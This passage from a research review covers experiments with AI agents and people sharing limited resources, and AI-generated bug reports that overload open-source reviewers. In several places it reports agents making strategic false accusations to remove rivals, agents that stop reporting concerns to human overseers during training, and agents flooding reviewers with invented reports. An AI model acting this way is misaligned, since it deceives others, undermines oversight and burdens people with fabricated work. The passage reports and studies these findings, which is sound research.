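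The type of prompt only roughly predicts behaviour. Gemini's strategies kept welfare high in groups of four even when every prompt favoured the individual, but in groups of 64 they reached only about half of the possible welfare range even when every prompt favoured the group. A developer that tested its agents only in small groups would miss the weaker results in large ones. Most commons strategies responded to how much stock was left rather than to how many others had held back, so they didn't work like trigger strategies.

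### More capable agents and more overload

Two studies from George Washington University suggest that more capable agents can make a shared resource work worse. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Over 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, larger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. Random choice would have worked better. Three agents that each request a single available unit with a probability of one third overload the resource in 25.9% of rounds. Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning draw the same conclusion from the same history and so act at the same time.

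The comparison between model sizes is weak evidence because other conditions differed between the runs. The larger models included GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran seven agents for 500 rounds on very small models such as GPT-2. The more "sophisticated" groups had a mixture of models and adjusted their behaviour to past results, but despite the title, their models were not larger. These changes increased overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but nearly eliminated it when the resource could serve well over half. The models only predicted the next number in a list of past demand, without reasoning about the resource, and separate code turned the prediction into a decision.

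In both studies, an agent also wins a round by staying away from an overloaded resource. When the resource in Johnson's experiment could serve only one agent, the most elaborate groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time, so staying away usually won. A deployer gets no such reward for sparing an overworked team of reviewers if its rivals keep using that team. Capacity also resets after every round, so these experiments are about bad timing more than greed. They are relevant to reviewers' daily hours but not to the slow loss of their skill.

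### Capacity that goes unused

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found underuse rather than overuse. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to complete one job on either of two servers. One server was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed that server as down.

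In one version of the test, agents running OpenAI's gpt-6-luna missed 61% of their deadlines. When the researchers added a 69-word explanation that the server could recover, this fell to 7%. The explanation did not include when the server would recover or an instruction to try it. A reminder of similar length with no new information reduced missed deadlines only to 52%.

Once agents knew that the server worked, too many of them chose it. In another test, nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could complete six while the other could complete two. After Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw a record of one successful request, all nine chose the recovered server, which completed six jobs while the other server sat idle. The agents had received identical prompts, with no instructions about which two should use the other server. All five models in the study left some capacity unused after learning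 that the server worked. With two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, more jobs were completed when the researchers gave each agent a different number, without explaining its purpose.

Underusing a shared safeguard doesn't damage it, but can weaken the norm of limiting use. If a project hires more reviewers, careful deployers who keep to last year's limit give up useful work and give their rivals an advantage without protecting the safeguard any further.

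### A model trained on a team reward

Most of the agents described so far ran on general-purpose models that their developers had not trained for teamwork. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents, with a single reward for the whole team. At several points during training, they tested the model in social dilemmas it had not been trained on.

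In the commons test, agents that fished from a shared stock requested 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. The agents knew the quota, so the test measured whether they would respect it, not whether they could work it out. No agent faced a rival that used a different model and ignored the quota.

The results were less stable in a public goods game, where each agent decides how much of its money to contribute to the group. Without punishment, agents trained on a shared reward contributed an average of 81% after 100 training steps, 31% after 150 and about half near the end. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

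A possible explanation comes from another test, in which agents chose between a large prize that required enough others to join in and a smaller guaranteed one. The share that chose the large prize fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed prize more often in their reasoning, which did not become more openly selfish. A restraint norm could fail in the same way, because it also depends on deployers' confidence in each other.

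### Why agents take too much or too little

The experiments differ in what the agents know and in whether overuse has lasting effects.

| Experiment | What agents know about the limit | Does overuse reduce later supply? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The reserve and its expected regrowth, but no quota | Yes | Overuse once demand exceeds regrowth |
| Willis and colleagues, commons game | The rules and how many held back last time | Yes | Restraint partly survives in groups of 4 but not of 64 |
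| Mori and Johnson | The capacity and the number of agents | No | Frequent overload |
| Ezaki and colleagues | An outdated report | No | Unused capacity |
| Zarov and colleagues, commons test | The sustainable quota | Yes | Use close to the quota |

A stated quota probably makes the biggest difference. The energy agents could see how much the reserve would grow, but to work out a safe amount, each had to guess what the other three would take. A quota removes the need to guess. However, the model that respected the quota also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quota's effect. If the quota does explain the result, deployers could prevent some overuse by agreeing on a number and putting it in their agents' instructions.

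Giving agents more feedback can improve or worsen their results. When Ezaki and colleagues showed agents how many requests each server had received, the counts sometimes revealed that the failed server was working again. In one condition with Claude Haiku 5.5, showing the counts reduced missed deadlines from 74% to 20%. But in a test where neither server failed, the same kind of information made gpt-6-luna agents switch servers together. All sixteen chose the larger server, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all moved to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back.

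The layout of a report also affected what the agents did. After being told the server could recover, 1% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried letting it recover when they had a compact report, but 99% did when they had a longer one with the same capacity figures and clearer labels. A deployer's restraint could therefore change when someone redesigns the page showing the reviewers' backlog, even if the company's policy stays the same.

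Mixing models has less predictable effects. Identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same time, which is a concern when many businesses build on the same few models. But in Johnson's experiment, mixing models made overload worse when capacity was scarce. Staggering companies' requests would solve this problem more directly than buying different models.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

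*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting agents to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games with two or three players. Every agent was told to maximise its own points.

One of the games is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. The researchers added one of these mechanisms at a time:

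- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but players can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator:** Players can let a third party choose for them under a published rule. For example, it may cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does.
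- **Contract:** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2, it keeps only 1, so cooperating is better.

The players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after higher-earning models have spread through the population under replicator dynamics.

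| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation with fuller records | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition has opposite effects here and in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. Without a mechanism, copying successful players eliminates what little cooperation there is, but with one, it eliminates models that play badly, such as GPT-4o, and cooperation becomes almost universal. The effect of market pressure on deployers' restraint therefore depends on whether restraint is already profitable when companies start copying each other.

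Reputation was the least effective of the four mechanisms. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, and adding detail to the records worsened the results. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among these players, so the agents failed to use information that would have helped them. A public register of deployers' behaviour may likewise achieve little unless somebody has a reason to act on it. The learners that Vinitsky and colleagues studied had such a reason.

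A contract would also work in theory for the five deployers in the earlier example, where overuse is worth 2 more than restraint. If each overuser had to pay 0.6 to each of the other four, it would lose 2.4, more than it gained from overuse, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the others did. Unlike a fine, the payments would stay within the group. But all five would have to sign, and somebody would have to detect overuse and enforce the payments. *CoopEval* assumes detection and payment, and none of its four games has a stock that overuse can deplete.

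### Agents that report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied groups where agents can report each other for breaking rules and the penalty is removal from the game. One of their three settings is a fishery adapted from GovSim, with 4 to 20 agents and 15 rounds. Agents compete for attention on social media in the second setting and for chatbot users in the third.

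Half of the agents in each group were bad actors. The researchers made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games, and others by prompting the model to win at all costs. Under the simplest rule, a single report removed an agent. In the fishery, the prompted bad actors filed so many false reports that most agents had been removed within three rounds.

The specially trained bad actors behaved differently. They filed many false reports in the two contests for users, but their reports in the fishery were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is strategic. Removing any competitor helps an agent win users, but in a fishery an agent gains most by removing those that overfish. Deployers share a safeguard and also compete for customers, so they have reason both to report real overuse and to falsely accuse a successful rival of it.

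Checking each report before acting on it helped in almost every setting, but an agent that lied could try again in the next round. Removing any agent that filed a false report worked very well against constant abuse, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In one setting, it did worse than removing agents at random.

The most consistent method gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

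reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty points)

Reports from agents with a low reputation count less toward triggering a check. If each false report adds one penalty point, an agent with ten valid and ten false reports still has a reputation of 0.52, not far below the starting value of 0.67. The better version increases the penalty with each false report. If the penalties are 3 points, then 6, then 9 and so on, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.07. This version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

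All of these methods need agents that are willing to report. Zarov and colleagues tested this in a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee. No agent took control, but reporting almost stopped during training. After 50 training steps, agents raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run. From step 100 onwards, they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. This may be because the training never rewarded reports to anyone outside the team. If companies train their agents similarly, a sanctions scheme that relies on those agents' reports may miss most breaches.

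### Whether restrained deployers lose out

These experiments can also partly test the claim by Reid and colleagues that rivals soon extract more than any deployer that voluntarily holds back. Part of the claim is simple arithmetic, since a deployer that takes less gets less in the short run. It is less certain that this leads deployers to stop holding back.

The simulation by Willis and colleagues supports the claim for groups of 64 but not for groups of four. In the large groups, an overuser nearly doubles its take and is barely affected by the damage. In the small groups, users who favoured the group remained a majority without any enforcement, and the commons stayed productive. Businesses that build on other companies' models are closer to the large groups, while the few developers of leading models are closer to the small ones.

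Restraint also does better when it is conditional. In *CoopEval*, cooperation in repeated games survived competition without outside enforcement, because players could respond to a partner that defected. In Chassang's simulation, refusing to trade with selfish farms gave similar protection. The claim is therefore most convincing for a deployer that holds back regardless of what its rivals do, in a large group where nobody can tell who is overusing the safeguard.

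Restraint can also fail without a greedier type of agent taking more than the others. In the energy experiment, all four agents had the same model and the same goal, yet they emptied the reserve. Penalties for a few offenders would not have addressed this, but a quota or an agent that plans further ahead might have.

### Between a prompt and a company

Agents in these experiments pursue artificial payoffs, such as points or simulated electricity, because a prompt tells them to, and no company's survival depends on the results. A company's agent usually has a narrower task, such as finding bugs, and its instructions may not mention the reviewers. Overuse is therefore probably more likely than in the experiments, where the prompt is mainly about the shared resource.

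That prompt also gives the stock as a number, so the energy agents could read the exact level of the reserve in every round, and they still ran it down. No such figure exists for reviewers' skill or goodwill, so real agents would have to infer damage to either from slower replies or more rejections, which could have other causes.

Most of the commons experiments used small, inexpensive models, often with little reasoning effort. Better models may plan further ahead, as Gemini did with more reasoning effort. But Ezaki and colleagues included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort, and those groups also left capacity unused. Better reasoning by each agent may therefore not solve coordination problems.

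The largest gap in these experiments is that no deployer chooses or replaces the agents. The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study come closest to deployers, but they copy each other according to a fixed formula. A real company could see that its agents were overwhelming reviewers and impose a limit the same day, or it could replace a restrained agent because a competitor's agent was finding more bugs. Either decision could affect the outcome more than the agents' own behavior, and would depend on how the people in charge respond to a shared loss.

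## Experiments with people on shared pools, uncertain limits and antibiotics

Students and online volunteers have played games that resemble the shared safeguard problem for small sums of real money, and doctors have taken part in trials about a real shared defence, the power of antibiotics to kill bacteria. In these studies, researchers observed choices that the models only assume. No experiment has put the managers of AI companies in charge of a shared safeguard.

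### Talk and fines in a shared pool

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether people can limit their use of a common pool without an outside authority. The covenants are promises, and the sword is the power to fine each other. Ostrom (1999) gives the design and the numbers.

Groups of eight people played 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, everyone received either 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between two markets. The safe market paid 5 cents per token. The other market was a common pool, where each token earned 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group put in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, when each of those tokens earned 14 cents. But a player who added one more still got almost 14 cents for it instead of 5, and the other seven players bore most of the resulting loss. Selfish players would keep adding tokens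 until the pool held 64 and each token in it earned only 7 cents.

Ostrom reports each group's earnings from the pool, above what the safe market would have paid, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Selfish play would achieve about 40%. Groups that could not talk averaged 37% when each player had 10 tokens and −3% when each had 25, so the groups with 25 would have earned slightly more by putting everything in the safe market. Players typically put more into the pool until the return fell sharply, cut back, and then began increasing again. The pool was fully restored every round, unlike a safeguard that recovers slowly, so these swings cost the players only money.

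In other groups, the players sat in a circle and talked before each round, then made their choices in private. They could agree on a limit but had no way to enforce it, and they saw only the group's total, so they never learned who had cheated. Groups with 10 tokens each still achieved close to 100% of the possible gain. Players broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. With 25 tokens each, the temptation was greater:

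| Rules for groups with 25 tokens each | Share of possible gain | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | No promises made |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 39%, before the cost of fining | No promises made |
| One conversation, then fines | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | Not reported |
| Limit and fines chosen by the group | 93% | 4% |

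A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. Players did this often, although selfish players never would, because the punisher pays while everyone benefits. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but some players who had been fined seemed to take revenge on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. When players couldn't talk to each other, the fees and fines cancelled out everything the group had gained.

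The last row of the table comes from six groups of experienced players who could decide whether to have fines. Four groups agreed on a limit and a scale of fines. The other two did not, and they achieved 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. Part of this difference may come from the players themselves, since people who agree on rules may also be more inclined to keep them.

The players did better than the theory of finite games predicts. They knew the session would last two hours at most, so by backward induction they should have overused the pool throughout, whether or not they could talk. They scolded or fined offenders, who tended to return to the agreed limit, and didn't use permanent trigger strategies. This is encouraging for deployers, because a scolding or a fine leaves a safeguard intact.

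It is less clear that scolding would work on companies. The players sat face to face with less than a dollar at stake per round, while a manager may please shareholders by doing something that disappoints rivals. The finding about fines probably carries over better. Penalties helped far more once the players had talked about what they were enforcing. Similarly, the language-model agents in *CoopEval* cooperated most under contracts they had proposed and voted on themselves.

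### Limits that nobody can state

Ostrom's players had a table showing what each token would earn, but deployers have nothing similar for a safeguard. Reviewers might cope with a growing number of reports for months and then quit at about the same time, and nobody can say in advance how many reports would make them quit.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this kind of ignorance affects cooperation. They were interested in climate change but did not mention it to the participants. They name antibiotic resistance and fishing quotas as problems with the same structure.

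Four hundred students recruited at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. The students first announced a target for the group and a pledge for themselves, neither binding, and then bought their chips in a single round.

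Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. If nine members buy 15 each, the tenth can make the group safe by spending €6 on another 15. Buying one chip fewer would save that student €1 but cause a loss of more than €15. A student who trusts the others to buy their share therefore has a selfish reason to buy the last share.

For other groups, a spinning wheel picked the required number of chips, from 100 to 200, after everyone had bought theirs. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 including the ordinary payment. Once the cheap chips are gone, a student must pay €1 for a chip that is worth €0.20 to that student and €2 to the group. The students then face the same problem as the five deployers who decide only once.

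| What the group knew | Average pledge | Average purchase | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required number and size of the loss | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Required number only | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of the loss only | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Each of the two failures in the first row happened because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. A known limit gives everyone a reason to cooperate, but if the group aims exactly at the limit, a single defector can make the group fail.

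Students who did not know the required number pledged slightly more than those who did, but then bought about half of what they had pledged. About four in five of them broke their pledges, compared with one in fifty of those who knew the number. A generous pledge is therefore weak evidence of restraint when people don't know the limit.

Not knowing the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI safeguards, research into the point at which a safeguard fails would help cooperation more than research into exactly how bad the failure would be.

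That research would have to be precise. A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups succeed when the uncertainty is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp change in between. With the payoffs above, the change should come when the range of possible limits is about 15 chips wide, because each chip then lowers the risk by one fifteenth, which is worth €1 to the buyer and so covers its price. The students would need to know the limit to within about 5%, and nobody knows a review team's breaking point that precisely.

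According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), people cooperate a little more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

Suppose the five deployers know that their reviewers will quit if they receive more than 100 reports in a week, and each deployer sends 20. Nobody wants to send one more, because all five would lose the reviewers. If the limit is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, one more report raises the risk of losing them by only one percentage point. A deployer then sends it whenever the report is worth more than 1% of what the deployer would lose if the reviewers quit. All five can reason this way about every report.

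The reviewers could set a limit of their own. If they announced that they would close to outside reports for a month after receiving 90 in a week, deployers would face a known limit that was probably safer than the unknown one. For this to work, each deployer would have to believe the announcement and know how many reports the others were sending. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives directly, as the Montreal Protocol did when it restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

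Unlike the students, who acted only once, real deployers can watch for signs of strain and cut back in time. But the signs may be misleading. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that boats can keep making good catches while a fish stock is close to collapse, because fishing technology has improved or the remaining fish gather together. Similarly, reviewers who approve reports without reading them could look as productive as ever.

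### A race between two companies

Neither of these experiments includes a prize for beating the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) puts people in direct competition. The 340 participants who finished were volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Their average age was about 28, and 44% of those in the main analysis were South African. The experiment therefore shows how ordinary people respond to a race, and companies with boards, lawyers and engineers may respond differently.

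Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

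In each round, both players also earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

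The prize makes a small lead valuable. If both players choose safe development for nine rounds, each ends with 59 points. If one chooses unsafe development once, that player wins the whole prize and has about 110 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, so that player can expect about 99 points. The other is left with fewer than 9. A player who expects the other to choose unsafe development therefore has a reason to do the same.

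Fernández Domingos and Han compared people's choices with the equilibria of a simplified game that allows only four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices in the simplified game's equilibrium | Unsafe choices by participants after the first round |
|---|---|---|
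| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

People responded much less to the risk than the theory predicted. The researchers had expected fewer unsafe choices at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict behaviour in the race. An evolutionary version of the model reproduced the general pattern, but fitted best when imitation depended only weakly on payoffs.

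The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect disappeared or reversed. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations suggested that players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, perhaps because that was how they had got ahead.

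The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high after the opponent had made an unsafe choice. But in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had not planned to test either effect, so a new experiment would have to confirm both.

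If the effect of the opponent's move is real, letting deployers see what their rivals do has a drawback, because they can copy a breach as well as punish it. Ostrom's players could talk about overuse or fine the person responsible, but players in the race could respond to an unsafe rival only through their own development choices.

The experiment also leaves out the shared loss, since an unsafe choice put only that player's own earnings at risk. Deployers pass most of the damage on to others, so they would have less reason to be careful than these participants had. Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell from the results how much more safely people would have chosen without one.

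### Doctors and a defence that wears out

Antibiotics resemble a shared safeguard. A course of treatment kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so heavy prescribing by some doctors makes the drugs less useful to everyone's patients. Each doctor sees little of this damage but faces patients who ask for prescriptions. *Prevention of antibiotic resistance*, a research review, cites figures from a British health institute that nine in ten general practitioners (family doctors) feel pressure to prescribe antibiotics, and that 97% of patients who ask for them get them.

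Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, tested a cheap way to reduce antibiotic prescribing in England. From more than 1,500 medical practices whose prescribing rates were in the top 20% for their area, they randomly chose about half to receive a letter from the Chief Medical Officer, the government's senior medical adviser. The letter told doctors that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than theirs did, and listed three simple things they could do to prescribe less.

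Over the next six months, practices that received the letter wrote about 127 prescriptions per 1,000 people, and those that didn't wrote about 131, according to Oxford Health's *Reducing GP antibiotic prescribing through feedback* (2016). Medical Xpress' *Giving GPs feedback on their prescribing habits can reduce excessive use* (2016) puts the reduction at 3.3%, or more than 73,000 prescriptions, which is roughly 15 fewer per practice per month. The trial also tested information aimed at patients, which made no significant difference.

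A reduction this small would seldom bring an overloaded safeguard back within its capacity. In the earlier example, six deployers sent 108 reports a week to reviewers who could check 100. If all six cut back by 3.3%, the reviewers would still receive more than 104 a week, and the backlog would keep growing.

The trial also doesn't show that comparison with peers changed the doctors' behaviour. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, points out that the letter also had a prominent sender and included practical advice. The doctors may have responded mainly to learning that a senior official was watching their figures. The review found that peer comparison improved doctors' decisions in four of seven trials.

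An American pilot trial shows how easily such an effect can be misread. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) tested three ways to reduce prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. One asked doctors to justify each prescription, another suggested other treatments, and the third compared doctors with their peers. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% within a year, but none of the three measures had a significant link to the fall. Other possible causes are the course on the subject that all the doctors had first completed, their participation in a study of their prescribing, and a wider trend.

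*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials in children's medicine, gives more support for measuring doctors' performance. Programmes that held doctors accountable and gave them feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than those based on better communication, diagnostic guidance or digital tools alone.

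Six months is too short to tell whether a letter changes a habit. *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* describes how Public Health England, then the national health agency, went on to write to the heaviest prescribers every year. Yearly letters may maintain the effect, but they also make it impossible to tell from later prescribing how long a single letter works.

### Where deployers differ from doctors

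Doctors give up little when they follow the letter's advice, because an unnecessary antibiotic doesn't help the patient and refusing one doesn't lose them a market to a nearby practice. A deployer that limits its use of a shared safeguard, however, may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The antibiotic trials therefore probably overstate what peer comparison alone would achieve among competing companies.

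Data on GPs' prescribing are also public, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to run the English trial. Officials could therefore rank every practice without asking any of them for figures. In AI, the reports that a software project receives leave a similar record, but a developer's training methods do not. A ranking based on the companies' own figures would reward those that report the least.

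The letter's comparison also depends on most practices behaving better than the recipient. If nearly every deployer overuses a safeguard, telling one that it is typical could reassure it. Comparing its use with the safeguard's limit would avoid this problem, but would require an estimate of that limit. Shaming the worst fifth would also be hard in an industry with only a few leading developers, because the worst fifth might be a single company.

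Letters of this kind would be better suited to the many businesses and individuals that use other companies' models. A website that hosts thousands of software projects can see who sends the most reports and how many of those reports reviewers reject. It could tell the heaviest senders how they compare with everyone else, testing the message on a random half of them first, as the English trial did.

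## Reviewers' time and published tests under heavy use

Heavy use of AI has already visibly strained human review, a shared safeguard. Software projects can count the reports their reviewers receive, so their records give direct evidence of overuse and of how people respond to it. Heavy use has also damaged published tests of AI models, but much of that damage is hidden in the text that companies use for training.

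### From invented reports to accurate ones

Curl paid for security reports from April 2019 until the end of January 2026, spending over $100,000 and confirming 87 *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. In mid-2025 about two reports arrived each week, and three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every one. A single report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work, in a team where some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

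Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He then stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the motive for making things up.

The invented reports largely stopped in spring 2026. It is hard to tell how much the money had to do with it, because AI models were improving at the same time. Other projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise in volume. But junk reports had not disappeared everywhere. Google suspended its rewards for flaws in open-source software from 1 October after a surge of invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

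At curl, accurate reports replaced invented ones. By April the project was receiving a report every 20 hours, or more than eight a week, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *Daniel's week*. At the previous year's effort per report, the team would have needed between 13 and 101 hours a week to handle them, compared with 3 to 24 before.

In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the private mailing list for Linux security flaws "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* quotes his complaint that the developers spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that a flaw had already been fixed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. A public report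 at least lets other researchers see that the flaw has already been reported.

A month later, in June, GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, began letting projects limit how many *pull requests* an outsider may have open at once. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which somebody has to review. Developers merged about 25 million a month in January 2023 and over 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. GRASS, one project that adopted the limit, set it at 20 to avoid bothering its existing collaborators, according to Choinière's *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026). At that setting, 50 strangers could still leave 1,000 requests waiting. GitHub also acknowledges that the limit does nothing about a person who sends requests to hundreds of projects. The evidence that the limit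 helps consists of praise from a few maintainers, with no figures for the time it saved them.

The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) reported in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relief within days and caught up on other work, and that no emergency arose. But he expected a rush of postponed reports when the project reopened in August. Other projects whose security teams he belonged to took no break and kept receiving reports at much the same rate.

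According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop*, all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months up to October involved AI, and most were correct. From 26 October, curl made reports of low and medium severity public. Stenberg admits in *Scrutinize our assessments* that this does not reduce the work per report, though more people may share it. It also lets attackers learn of these flaws a little earlier, but curl accepted slightly weaker protection for its users to keep its reviewers going.

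### Why better AI does not end the overload

The reviewers' workload is the number of reports multiplied by the time each one takes. Better AI can increase both.

It increases the number because searching for flaws becomes cheap. Slides from a talk Stenberg gave in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), cite a scan of one company's software that cost $315 in AI fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, just sorting through them would have taken $128,000 worth of people's time, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

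Reports take longer to review as they become more accurate. A reviewer can often dismiss an obviously bad report in minutes, but a plausible one takes hours or days to assess. If it is correct, someone must also judge the flaw's severity, check the fix and write a public notice. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one in ten of the past year's reports led to a published vulnerability. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because proving a flaw harmless can be harder than proving it dangerous.

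In November, Anthropic scanned curl, which had volunteered for it. The project received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the weakness it described. Although 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something real, most were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Curl can't ignore even the minor vulnerabilities, because reporters can appeal to the international catalogue of vulnerabilities if a project refuses to list one.

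These reports can still do more good than harm. In September, an Anthropic researcher reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. If the researcher had found it in July, the report would have had to wait. A limit that treats every report alike can therefore delay reports of serious flaws. Which reports reviewers receive matters more than how many people use AI to look for flaws.

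Senders can do much of the selection themselves. Microsoft and GitHub scanned six open-source projects in November and found 9,791 possible problems. After removing duplicates and having their own specialists check the rest, they sent the maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. The developers had fixed 55 of these by mid-November. To send only about 1% of the findings, the companies had to pay for checks that they could have left to the maintainers. A company that skipped these checks would have spent less and could have claimed thousands of discoveries.

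AI may also reduce the load. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of Linux received more AI-written fixes than AI-written reports in November. Torvalds suggested that the trend might be starting to reverse, but added that most other parts of Linux had not reached that point. A good fix saves reviewers from writing one, but they still have to check it.

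### Which of Ostrom's principles projects have tried

Baltes, Cheong and Treude looked for the same pressures elsewhere in software by analysing 1,154 posts from 15 Reddit and Hacker News discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One team described having six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. Other developers said their employers required them to use AI whether or not it suited the task, and described rewards for producing more code. People who write about "slop" are mostly annoyed by it, so the posts are evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often.

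Baltes and colleagues then turned Ostrom's eight principles for lasting commons into proposals for software projects. The right-hand column of the table lists their proposals, and the middle column gives the closest thing a project or website has already tried.

| Principle | Tried so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
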